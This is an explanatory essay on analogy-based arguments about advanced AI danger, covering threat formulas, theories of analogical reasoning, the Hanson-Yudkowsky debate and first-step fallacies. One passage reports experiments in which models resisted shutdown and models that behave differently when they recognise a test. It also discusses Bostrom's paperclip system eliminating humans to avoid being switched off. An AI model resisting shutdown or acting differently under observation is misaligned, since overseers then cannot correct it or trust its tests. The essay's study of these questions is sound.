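# Arguments from Analogy about the Danger of Advanced AI: From Capability and Goals to Threat

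## What makes something a threat: capability, intent and feasibility

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people ordinarily need intelligence, such as writing, programming or playing chess. Some researchers and public figures warn that more advanced AI could do enormous harm, up to the extinction of humanity. Much of this warning concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so people on all sides argue by comparing AI with familiar things such as storms, weapons, evolution, rival species and pocket calculators. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy, which infers that because two things are alike in some respects, the unfamiliar one probably shares a further feature of the familiar one.

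In one common exchange of analogies, someone says that a machine has no goals and so can't be dangerous. Someone else replies that a hurricane has no goals either and still kills people. The first speaker agrees, but points out that a calculator is better than all of us at arithmetic and threatens no one.

The hurricane example shows that a thing can kill without wanting anything, so a lack of malice doesn't make it safe. The calculator example shows that superhuman skill doesn't by itself make a thing dangerous. Neither example supports a broader conclusion about AI. A hurricane is dangerous because of its wind and water and because there are houses in the way, and the example gives no reason to think that an AI system has a counterpart to either. A calculator does one kind of job, pursues no goals and can't affect anything beyond its own display, but an advanced AI system might differ from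 it in all these ways.

Assessing whether an AI system is a threat involves asking what it could do (capability), what it would try to do (intent), and whether the attempt would succeed despite the obstacles (feasibility). The hurricane analogy addresses intent, by showing that harm doesn't require it, and the calculator analogy addresses capability, by showing that it isn't enough to make something dangerous. Yet speakers routinely treat either analogy as an answer to all three questions.

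### The three terms, applied to machines

Capability is what a system can do when it, or someone using it, tries. A program that could write a computer virus has that capability even if nobody ever asks it to.

Narrow systems, such as calculators and chess programs, are built for one kind of task, while general-purpose systems can do many. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) gives writing, coding, translating and generating images as examples. Most current general-purpose systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to *Converging Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists study of AI and global security, by May 2026 the leading systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help plan projects with many steps, though their performance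 was uneven.

An AI agent is a general-purpose system with tools and some freedom to use them. A person sets an objective, and the agent chooses and carries out the intermediate steps, perhaps by running programs or sending messages. A calculator has no intermediate steps to choose, which is one reason it is a poor analogy for an agent. But whether a system is narrow or general does not determine whether it is dangerous. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that some writers expect catastrophe from systems that lack general intelligence but have a few extremely powerful abilities.

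Intent, in the sense that matters here, is what a system tends to bring about, judged by how it selects its actions. If a road is closed, a satellite-navigation program finds another route, and if that one is closed too, it finds a third. Saying that the program is trying to get the driver to the station is a good way to predict what it will do next, and we can say this without believing that the program has any desire to get there. A boulder rolling downhill has no intent in this sense, because it stops at the first wall instead of finding a way around. People can use the word this way whether they think that no machine could ever have a mind or that some already do.

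It also matters who has the intent. When a fraudster uses a language model to write convincing letters, the fraudster supplies the intent and the model supplies the capability. If an AI agent with a harmless objective picks a harmful step towards it, no person intends the harm, so one has to look at how the system chooses its actions. The Federation of American Scientists discusses both cases. People who regard AI as a powerful but ordinary technology still see humans as the main source of threat, with AI amplifying what they can do. Those who expect increasingly autonomous systems worry about the behaviour of the systems themselves.

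Kasirzadeh describes the orthogonality thesis, a well-known claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a system's intelligence and its goals are independent variables. If that is right, "it will be too clever to do anything so stupid" is a bad argument, and so is "it will be powerful, hence hostile". But the thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable any of them are.

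Researchers can measure propensity, a system's tendency to behave in a given way under given conditions, as the testable counterpart of intent. Propensity differs from capability even when the same experiment seems to reveal both. The Federation of American Scientists describes some controlled demonstrations in which models with broad goals and an opportunity to disobey resisted shutdown. Critics reply that showing a model can do this in an artificial setting falls well short of showing that it is likely to do so unprompted in ordinary use. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour outside it.

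Feasibility is whether a harmful outcome is achievable given access, resources, physical limits and resistance. A skilled and determined burglar may still be unable to open a vault before the guard comes round. The nearest standard term is vulnerability. The *Vulnerability (degree)* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces the US Department of Homeland Security's measure for deliberate attacks, which is the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds. Unlike an adversary's capability or intent, vulnerability reflects choices by designers, operators and institutions on the defender's side. For that reason, in the Federation's view, it is often the part that defenders can change most directly.

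### Hazard, threat and risk

A hazard, such as bleach under the sink, is a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts the capabilities of AI models as hazards because they can serve good or bad ends. Knowledge of biology that helps a medical researcher may also help someone who wants to make a weapon.

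"Threat" has a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, found in the Homeland Security definition that FEMA, the US disaster agency, repeats, a threat is anything that has or indicates the potential to do harm, including natural occurrences as well as people. In the strict sense, which is usual in security analysis, a threat is an actor with both the capability and the intent to do harm. A hurricane is therefore a threat in the loose sense but only a hazard in the strict one. Some of the disagreement over the hurricane and the calculator arises because people use the word differently without noticing.

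The Department of Homeland Security defines risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by its likelihood and consequences. So a grave hazard can pose a small risk if the harm is very unlikely.

The strict sense of threat has a formula attached. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a paper of 1958 by J. David Singer, an American political scientist writing about the arms race:

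Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either is zero. If the two were added, a large amount of either would be enough for a large threat. A surgeon holding a scalpel has high capability but almost no intent, and a furious toddler has strong intent but almost no capability, so neither is much of a threat. A rival can therefore be made less threatening by reducing either its capability or its intent. Singer proposed reducing capability by having states hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping. In Greenhough's account, the Cold War threat eventually went to zero because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

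Singer wrote "perception" and "estimated" in his formula, and defence analysts later dropped both words. The words matter because the formula describes how dangerous one side believes the other to be, and that belief can be wrong about either capability or intent. Analysts have often judged by capability alone because tanks and missiles leave traces that an outsider can count, while intentions are far easier to hide.

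The Federation of American Scientists keeps the short form, threat = intent × capability, and places it inside a larger one:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Written out in full, risk is the product of intent, capability, vulnerability and consequence. The point of separating them is practical, since someone who wants less risk can work on whichever term will move. Cold War hotlines and early-warning protocols made the superpowers less vulnerable to misreading each other, and arms treaties limited the consequences by capping arsenals. Vaccination against polio cut vulnerability and transmission without wiping out the virus. (The polio example works only in the loose sense of threat. A virus has no intent, and the Federation's own formula would give it a threat of zero.)

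The Federation's paper presents this as a heuristic and warns against reading it as a literal equation, because the terms affect one another. Attackers adapt to defences, and weaknesses move when defenders patch them. The paper predicts that AI will make the terms even harder to separate. Complex systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed, their developers often cannot explain why, and several systems that each work as intended can produce a bad result together, as automated trading programs have done in financial markets. The standard theories of how organisations run dangerous technology safely also assume that human operators stay in charge, and the paper expresses doubt that this will hold as AI takes on more critical functions. Poor oversight is a vulnerability, but if it lets an AI system pursue harmful ends of its own, it has also produced a threat, and one can no longer estimate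 the two separately and multiply them.

### A worked example

Making each factor a probability conditional on the ones before it deals with part of this problem and keeps the multiplication. For example, the outcome might be that an AI agent deliberately shuts down a national power grid within some fixed period. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

- The chance that a system exists with the skills to do it is 0.8.
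- The chance that such a system would try, given that it has the skills, is 0.1.
- The chance that the attempt succeeds, given both the skills and the attempt, is 0.2.

The product is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.016, or 1.6 per cent.

Suppose someone argues that AI will soon be able to shut down the grid and that we should therefore expect it to happen. She has given a value for only one factor, 0.8 for capability. Using 0.8 as the answer assumes that the other two factors are both 1. If she would have accepted 0.1 and 0.2 for them when asked, her answer is fifty times too high by her own estimates. Usually nobody asks, and the two 1s are easy to miss because she never states them.

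She may have good reasons for higher values. Perhaps capable systems will tend to seek control whatever their goals, or perhaps a system clever enough to attack the grid will also be clever enough to get past its defenders. Raising intent to 0.5, for example, would raise the product to 0.08. But an analogy that supports only the value for capability doesn't support these further claims about intent and feasibility. The calculator argument makes the opposite mistake. It sets intent to zero because a calculator has none, which makes the product zero however capable the system is.

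It is reasonable to set intent near 1 in one kind of case, misuse. Suppose that ten million people have access to a dangerous capability and that one in a million would use it to do harm (these figures are also invented). About ten people would then make the attempt, and if they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is below one in twenty thousand. Nearly all the uncertainty is then about capability and feasibility. The same reasoning doesn't transfer to an AI system acting on its own, because nothing comparable guarantees that a motive will be present.

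Multiplying the factors can also understate the risk if they are treated as independent. An agent that can choose its moment will tend to attack when the defences are weak, so its chance of success given an attempt may be much higher than its chance on an average day. If such links are ignored, almost any outcome can be made to look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. A small product also doesn't settle what to do, because the consequence may be large. Most governments would worry about a 1.6 per cent chance of losing a power grid.

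### Harm without an attempt

The calculation above covers only harm that results from an attempt. It gives zero whenever intent is zero, but hurricanes cause harm without intent, and AI may too.

The larger risk model applies to hurricanes because it uses "threat" in the loose sense. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) uses Hurricane Katrina as its example. The threat term covers the storm, vulnerability is the chance that the protective system fails under the load, and no term represents intent. New Orleans had levees, flood walls, gates and pumping stations built to withstand a storm of a chosen severity. In some places the surge exceeded the design level and went over the top. Elsewhere the system failed at water levels it was designed to withstand, because the soil beneath was weaker than the engineers had expected.

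AI can also cause harm that nobody intended. Chin classifies harms by whether anyone intended them and whether the model was competent. A model may succeed at something nobody wanted or fail at something people did want. He avoids the phrase "threat modelling" for AI risk in general because it implies a threat actor, and some of the risks have none. In the invented example, the probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of no attempt is 0.92. If an AI system that helps run the grid brings it down by mistake in 5 per cent of the cases without an attempt, that adds 0.046 to the 0.016 from deliberate attack, for a total of 0.062. Proof that AI systems would never intend harm would remove about a quarter of that risk.

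Some harms don't fit even this scheme. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions (misinformation, lost privacy, economic instability) weaken a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a collapse. This path involves no attempt whose chance of success we could estimate, and there may be no single system to blame.

An example from Bostrom, which she also discusses, has features of both deliberate and accidental harm. A superintelligent system has the goal of making as many paper clips as possible and gets rid of human beings because they might switch it off. It bears them no ill will, and its designers didn't want this outcome. It still belongs with the deliberate cases if intent is defined by how a system selects actions. The system picks the harmful step because of what that step achieves, and if people blocked that step,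 it would look for another way to achieve the same thing. A hurricane, by contrast, doesn't change its path because engineers have strengthened a levee.

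## How an argument from analogy works and when it supports its conclusion

Philosophers call the familiar case in an argument from analogy the source and the less familiar one the target. The premises are that the source has features A and B and that the target has A. The conclusion is that the target probably also has B, or something like it.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way in 1785 about life on other planets. They orbit the sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does. They turn on their axes, and several have moons. The Earth has living things on it, so Reid thought it reasonable to suppose that the other planets might have them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out his argument in a table, with Mars as the target:

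| | Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known | orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| Known | has a moon | has moons |
| Known | turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| Known | subject to gravity | subject to gravity |
| Inferred | supports life | may support life |

The layout comes from Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, who used it in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). We can read across the rows to see how alike the two planets are, then down the Earth's column to ask whether the features at the top have anything to do with the one at the bottom. Reid pointed to many similarities but gave little reason to think that a planet's moon or rotation matters to life.

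Hesse also borrowed three terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities between source and target, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of features of the source that nobody has yet been able to check in the target. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, because if we already knew that the target had B, we wouldn't need to infer it. In Reid's day nobody knew whether Mars had oceans or breathable air. We now know that it has neither, so both features have moved to the negative analogy and his argument is weaker.

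### Why counting likenesses fails

One might try to judge an analogy by comparing the number of similarities with the number of differences. John Stuart Mill proposed something close to this in the nineteenth century. He reasoned that if two things we know well agree in nine properties out of ten, the chance that they agree in some further property is 0.9.

Likenesses and differences are hard to count because properties don't come in distinct units. Orbiting the sun and getting light from it could count as one likeness or two. The properties raised in an argument also aren't a random sample. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, an advocate picks out likenesses and a critic picks out differences, so the tally depends heavily on who makes it.

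Many similarities also have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do so.

An additional similarity can weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more today than it did then. But cold is an obstacle to life, and the Antarctic microbes survive despite it. The analogy therefore supports the claim that life existed on ancient Mars better than the claim that it exists there now, even though ancient Mars was less like Antarctica.

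Hesse set three conditions for an acceptable argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable features. In the source, those features must be causally connected with the feature we want to infer. And the two cases must not differ in any property essential to the source. For example, scientists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, since it flows from hot places to cold ones. But a fluid is conserved as it flows, and Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable once scientists learned that heat isn't.

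Her conditions are roughly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the electricity that people made in laboratories, including the colour of the light and the crackling noise. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. His argument was a good one even though he knew of no causal connection between the twelve likenesses and the attraction to pointed metal. He ended it by calling for an experiment to test the prediction.

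### Bartha's two tests

Paul Bartha, a philosopher who has written a book about these arguments, *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), replaces Hesse's conditions with two tests.

- **Prior association.** In the source, there must be a clear link between the shared features and the feature we want to infer. It can be a cause, but a mathematical proof or a strong correlation will also do.
- **Potential for generalisation.** There must be some reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

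The reasoning behind a 1934 discovery passes both tests. A pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing compounds with a structure similar to morphine's to find a drug against spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, a reaction he had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might relieve pain as well. Morphine produces both effects, and nothing he knew about meperidine ruled out the second. Trials on animals and then on people showed he was right.

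The argument from the harmless calculator to harmless AI fails the first test, because a calculator is harmless due to its inability to affect anything beyond its display, not its skill. If we make that inability the shared feature, the argument fails the second test for any AI agent with tools, since the agent can affect things beyond its display. The revised argument does give some support for the harmlessness of a system that only returns answers to a person. A critic would have to find a relevant difference, such as people acting on the answers without checking them.

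The second test rules out only *known* differences, so the less we know about the target, the easier the test is to pass. This weakness matters a good deal for AI. Mill dismissed Reid's argument because too little was known about the planets. Bartha claims only that when an analogy passes the tests, its conclusion is worth investigating, not that the conclusion has any particular probability.

### Norton's objection to general tests

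John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks the search for general tests is a mistake because no formula separates good analogies from bad ones. In his view, a fact about the particular case justifies the inference. *The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021) describes several analogies that failed even though a causal link seemed to support them. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, yet whales have none. Sound and water waves need a medium, so physicists inferred that light must have one too, which they called the ether. That idea lost support after Einstein's theory of relativity.

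Norton's best example of a success is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part, just as sunlight on Earth reaches the mountain tops before the plains at sunrise. According to Norton, the argument rests on one fact, that the dark patches on the moon are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. Given that fact, there must be mountains, and geometry gives their height, which Galileo put at up to four miles. The comparison with Earth is hardly needed, since Galileo could just as well have described a man turning his head beside a lantern, so that the light catches the tip of his nose first.

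Norton's approach also explains how one analogy can be good for some conclusions and poor for others. In the 1930s physicists compared the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid, which surface tension holds together. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the likenesses and differences, but they judged the model by comparing its predictions with measurements, not by weighing one list against the other. The model predicted that a nucleus becomes unstable when the square of its number of protons, divided by its total number of protons and neutrons, reaches about 42. For the common form of uranium the figure is 92² / 238, or nearly 36, which is close enough to the limit to help explain why uranium splits readily. But the model put the energy levels of nuclei too far apart.

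Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula, but thinks Norton's theory fits only some analogies and that we need general criteria as well as facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Norton's account works when we can easily see what source and target have in common, but often that is what we are trying to find out. For example, nobody in Reid's position could have named the fact that would settle whether Mars had life.

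In practice the two views lead to much the same advice, which is to find what links A to B in the source and then look for it in the target. Norton is right that once we find the link there, we no longer need the source and can argue from the target directly. Nobody can look for the link in AI systems that don't exist yet, but Bartha's tests at least give the two sides something definite to argue about.

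### Possible, worth taking seriously, probable

A single case can prove that something is possible. Birds prove that a thing heavier than air can fly, and hurricanes prove that a thing without goals can kill. These conclusions are certain but very weak, because we can't tell from the existence of birds whether a particular machine will fly.

A conclusion can be more than possible but less than probable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as having enough initial support to deserve investigation. Many good analogies are meant to show only this much. Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals and plants to argue for natural selection, and he wrote that the analogy made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". It was a reason to check whether the hypothesis explained the facts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Failure by Analogy* similarly defends the idea of building a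 flying machine with flapping wings. Birds flap and fly, so flapping is a sensible thing to try, provided that nobody treats the guess as an established result.

To get from there to "probable", we need either reason to expect a causal link in the target or a base rate, meaning how often B has turned up in similar past cases. Suppose that chemists had tested fifty compounds that curl a mouse's tail and that forty of them relieved pain (invented figures). The next such compound would then have roughly an 80 per cent chance of relieving pain, even if nobody understood why. Statisticians call the fifty compounds the reference class. Advanced AI has no past cases, so anyone who wants a base rate has to use a reference class of other things, and different choices can give very different rates.

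Some analogies explain a claim without giving evidence for it. A teacher might compare an electric circuit to water in pipes so that her pupils can think of voltage as something like pressure. The laws for the two even have the same mathematical form. But she believes the law about circuits because people have measured circuits, and she would have just as much evidence for it without the comparison. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, distinguish the structure that an analogy explains from the new facts about the target that someone might infer from it.

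An analogy that brings out shared relations also invites us to carry over further conclusions, as Gentner notes in *Analogy* (2025). This makes it easy to slide from explaining to arguing. A pupil who has learned about circuits from pipes may expect electricity to pour out of a cut wire. Similarly, the satellite-navigation example explains what intent means in a machine, but it is not evidence that an AI system will pursue a dangerous goal. To check whether a comparison supports a claim or only explains it, one can remove the comparison and see whether the claim loses any support.

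### How far one analogy should move an estimate

Suppose that someone thinks a certain claim about AI has a 20 per cent chance of being true. She then hears a striking comparison in its favour. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives a way to work out how far her estimate should move. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

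Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are her odds before she hears the comparison, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. (To derive the formula, write out Bayes' theorem for the claim and again for its negation, and divide the first by the second. The overall probability of the evidence cancels.)

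The evidence here is that a speaker has produced a comparison this good. Suppose the speaker had a 60 per cent chance of producing one if the claim is true and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5.

- A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.
- Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375.
- Converting back gives 0.375 / 1.375, or about 27 per cent.

We can check this with whole numbers. Out of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. Speakers find a good comparison for 12 of the true ones and 32 of the false ones. So 12 of the 44 claims with a good comparison, or 27 per cent, are true.

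Now suppose that the speaker wanted to alarm his audience and would have found an alarming comparison whether or not the claim were true. Both probabilities are then the same, so the ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 20 per cent, however vivid the comparison is. The same applies if the speaker wanted to reassure people and compared AI to a calculator.

She can still learn something by examining the comparison herself. If she finds that it rests on a causal link, and that the link holds for AI too, then she has new evidence with a likelihood ratio of its own. The ratio would have to be 4 to bring her from 20 per cent to an even chance. (Adding up several comparisons raises a further problem, because they may all depend on the same assumption.)

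Using Bayes' theorem for analogies is problematic because most analogies draw on facts the listener already knew. If she knew all about hurricanes when she arrived at her 20 per cent, being reminded of them shouldn't change it, and multiplying again would count the same facts twice. Some philosophers conclude that an analogy should instead help set the prior. Norton goes further and denies that probability can serve as a universal logic of induction. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much better than chance a comparison has to be before it justifies a large change of mind.

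Experiments on the source of an analogy can sometimes provide new evidence. Physicists cannot experiment on a black hole, but they have built laboratory systems that obey closely matching equations. Some philosophers of physics argue that if these systems give off something like the radiation that theory predicts for black holes, that would be evidence about real black holes. Critics answer that nobody knows whether the equations describe real black holes. Experiments on present-day AI models are similar. They produce new evidence, but it applies to far more advanced models only if the same mechanism is at work in both.

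### Hanson and Yudkowsky on forecasting something new

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very fast. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They argued in part about how anyone can forecast something that has never happened.

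Hanson started from the history of economic growth. By his count, the growth rate had jumped three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Hanson (2006) had noted in *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* that each transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double in size. If the pattern held, the next transition would take less than fifteen years, and smart machines might cause it.

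Hanson was much more doubtful that one small group would come out of such a transition in charge of everything. His example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 planned to use computers to build better tools, and then use those to build better ones still. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show the public a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, and he asked why a self-improving AI should do any better than Engelbart's team.

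Yudkowsky answered that the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into improving the competitor, together with the way early wins make later ones easier. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team hadn't. He also thought farming didn't belong on Hanson's list, because it set the bar too low. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would build up advantages faster than human teams with tools.

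Yudkowsky had already attacked reasoning from similarity that June, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. According to the summary that MinibearRex (2012) reposted, he argued that two things may look alike but work quite differently, so understanding one seldom helps with the other unless they are similar at a deep level. Hanson took him to mean that nothing was similar enough to advanced AI for analogy to be useful, which left only causal modelling.

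Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, replied that this left out most of the ways people reason. An abstraction is a general concept, such as innovation or a growth rate, that applies to many different cases. Hanson argued that analogy and causal modelling are just two ways of using abstractions, and that a bad analogy is one whose abstractions give too little insight for the purpose. He preferred abstractions that economists had tested over decades, and claimed that, in those terms, humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds. He said Yudkowsky simply preferred a different set, built around optimisation.

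The next day Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, pressed Hanson on how he had chosen the category. Before we put AI in the same class as human intelligence, farming and industry, we need a reason to think it belongs there. Hanson answered in the comments that everything is new at some point, and that we can only make sense of it with concepts learned from older things.

Each man was right about the weak point in the other's position. Three transitions make a very small reference class, and testing a concept on past economies doesn't show that it will fit a machine that improves itself. Yudkowsky relied on a mechanism that nobody had seen a machine carry out on the scale he had in mind. One reader complained that his "cognitive algorithms" were themselves surface analogies, and that he could make them do whatever he wanted.

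Hanson and Yudkowsky were also closer in method than their labels suggest. Hanson had a causal story too, in which winners dominate less when rivals can copy them, and he thought that information had leaked more freely in the farming and industrial transitions than in earlier ones. Yudkowsky also drew on comparisons, using the triumph of human brains as part of his case for the power of feedback. They differed partly in their standards for trusting a concept, which could be that it has done well on many older cases or that it seems to capture what is different about the new one. *The Facts of the Matter* (2022) similarly argues against Norton that the main disputes about induction are about such standards and not the facts of the case. Still, people can measure some of the helpful facts as AI develops, such as how quickly rivals copy an advance and how much each generation of systems speeds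 up work on the next.

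## From skill at one task to general capability

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, another beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AI systems now write working software. People often argue that if machines have passed us at chess, Go and coding, they will sooner or later pass us at planning, persuasion, research and whatever else gives one group power over another.

People who argue this way may mean different things. Some think that a machine able to beat a chess champion must be intelligent in general. Others accept that a chess program can only play chess, but see machines' victories over people as a trend that will eventually reach every task. A third group gives little weight to chess and Go. They point out that a single current model can write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, and they take this as a sign of one general ability. This last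 argument is by far the strongest, and it requires different evidence from the other two.

### What a chess program's skill shows

In people, skill at chess is some evidence of other abilities. A girl who plays well at eight probably has a good memory and can plan ahead, and she uses the same brain for her schoolwork. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched millions of positions a second and scored them by rules that applied only to chess, so it couldn't have played draughts. In Bartha's terms, chess skill is linked to other abilities in the source (people), but because of a known difference, that link doesn't hold in the target (the machine).

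A task's difficulty for humans doesn't support the inference from skill at that task to general capability. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult and very hard to make one see and move like a one-year-old. We don't notice how much work our brains do when we cross a crowded pavement. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades was much harder for a machine.

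Few people who worry about AI rely on this version. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey hostile to the sceptics, report the complaint that computers mastered chess by brute force instead of general cognition. They accept that current methods might not lead to general intelligence, but argue that safety work takes a long time, so this uncertainty is a poor reason to delay it. That may be a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that skill at chess is evidence of general capability.

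### The first-step fallacy

The classic objection to treating early successes as a trend comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. People commit what he called the fallacy of the first step when they see a computer do something badly that it couldn't do at all before, and assume that doing it well only takes further engineering. Bar-Hillel thought the distance from not being able to do a task to doing it badly was usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it well.

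Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) describes how Bar-Hillel tried to argue at a 1967 conference that a computer's success at the start of a task doesn't show that it can finish it. His example was that a computer might play the first six or seven moves of a chess game well and still be unable to play the rest. The day before his talk, Seymour Papert of MIT announced that his colleague Richard Greenblatt had written a program that played like a talented person with two years' experience. Bar-Hillel told the audience that he seemed to have been wrong.

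He later went to MIT and played the program. It made its opening moves by the book, each within a second or so. On the tenth move, he deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program took about a minute and a half to reply, then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, strengthened this objection. Bar-Hillel had said that the later steps were longer than the first, but Dreyfus doubted that they led to the goal at all. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, as saying that calling such programs progress was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) similarly writes that climbing a hill does not guarantee that one will reach the sky by continuing. He also saw no reason to think that AI was possible.

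These comparisons are themselves arguments from analogy. They work well because we already know how high trees are and how far away the moon is, but nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. The monkey example, like the earlier one about birds, shows only that steady improvement can end far short of the goal.

Dreyfus had a more specific reason for doubt, which he gave in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*: "Intelligence is not a piecemeal affair". He argued that a computer might answer questions about toy blocks very cleverly, but without any concept of giving, needing or wanting, it would be less intelligent than "a calculating idiot". He thought these concepts were so bound up with the rest of human life that it might be impossible to spell them out for a computer.

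### How the early predictions turned out

For several decades, sceptics predicted AI's progress much better than optimists did. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, funding collapsed after systems that worked on simple examples failed on harder ones.

Later progress has counted against the sceptics' stronger claims. Computers learned to play the rest of the chess game. Bar-Hillel had also argued that good translation requires general knowledge. In his most famous example, "The box was in the pen", the pen must be a playpen if the box is a child's toy box, since a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Current language models have little trouble with such sentences. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus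 for suggesting that a computer couldn't move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, and robots have since played it against people.

Dreyfus may still have been right about the programs he was criticising. Programmers wrote their facts and rules by hand, and that approach never produced a machine that could hold a conversation on any subject. Language models learn how people use words like "give" and "want" from very large amounts of text, without anyone defining the concepts for them. Dreyfus had a good argument against hand-written rules, but he mistakenly applied it to every method.

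Where does this leave the list of machine victories? One way to turn a run of successes into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, which applies when we know nothing else about the chances. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it gives the next trial a probability of success of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If machines have come to surpass people at all ten tasks that researchers have tried, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92 per cent, that they will also do so at the eleventh.

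The rule assumes that the eleventh task is like the other ten, which is doubtful here. Chess, Go and coding all offer plenty of practice and clear results. A Go program can play itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time, and a computer can run code to check whether it passes its tests. Someone who negotiates a treaty gets very little practice and may not know for years whether she did well. The ten successes are therefore good evidence about another task with quick, clear feedback, but much weaker evidence about negotiating treaties.

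The list also leaves out tasks where progress fell short of predictions. Mitchell recounts that several car companies promised self-driving cars by 2020, and that Elon Musk said in 2019 that there would be over a million within a year. A fair sample of tasks would include driving and note how late it was. The list also mixes narrow systems with more general ones. The chess and Go machines were narrow, but most of the models that now write code also translate, summarise and answer questions about medicine. Coding belongs on the list as a skill, but this change in the kind of system matters more for generality.

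### Mitchell's continuum objection

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave the modern version of the objection in 2021. She named four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. The first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. If the two don't lie on a continuum, a better narrow system may not be any closer to a general one. Like Dreyfus, she thought the main obstacle was common sense, which includes basic knowledge about space, time, cause and other people, and the ability to use that knowledge in new situations.

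She gave three examples of achievements that people had hailed as steps towards something more general: Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Deep Blue and Watson fit her argument well, since neither led to a general-purpose system. But GPT-3 did turn out to be such a step, since it was an early member of the family of models that now includes OpenAI's most capable general-purpose systems.

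Skill at one task wouldn't have shown that GPT-3 was a bigger step towards general capability than Deep Blue. Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world, while GPT-3 wrote rather unreliable prose. A better clue was that predicting text draws on almost everything people write about, so improving at it could bring improvement elsewhere, whereas chess has no such connection with other subjects. This supports Mitchell's warning that success at a task doesn't measure progress towards general intelligence, but it also shows that progress on a task that looks narrow sometimes leads there.

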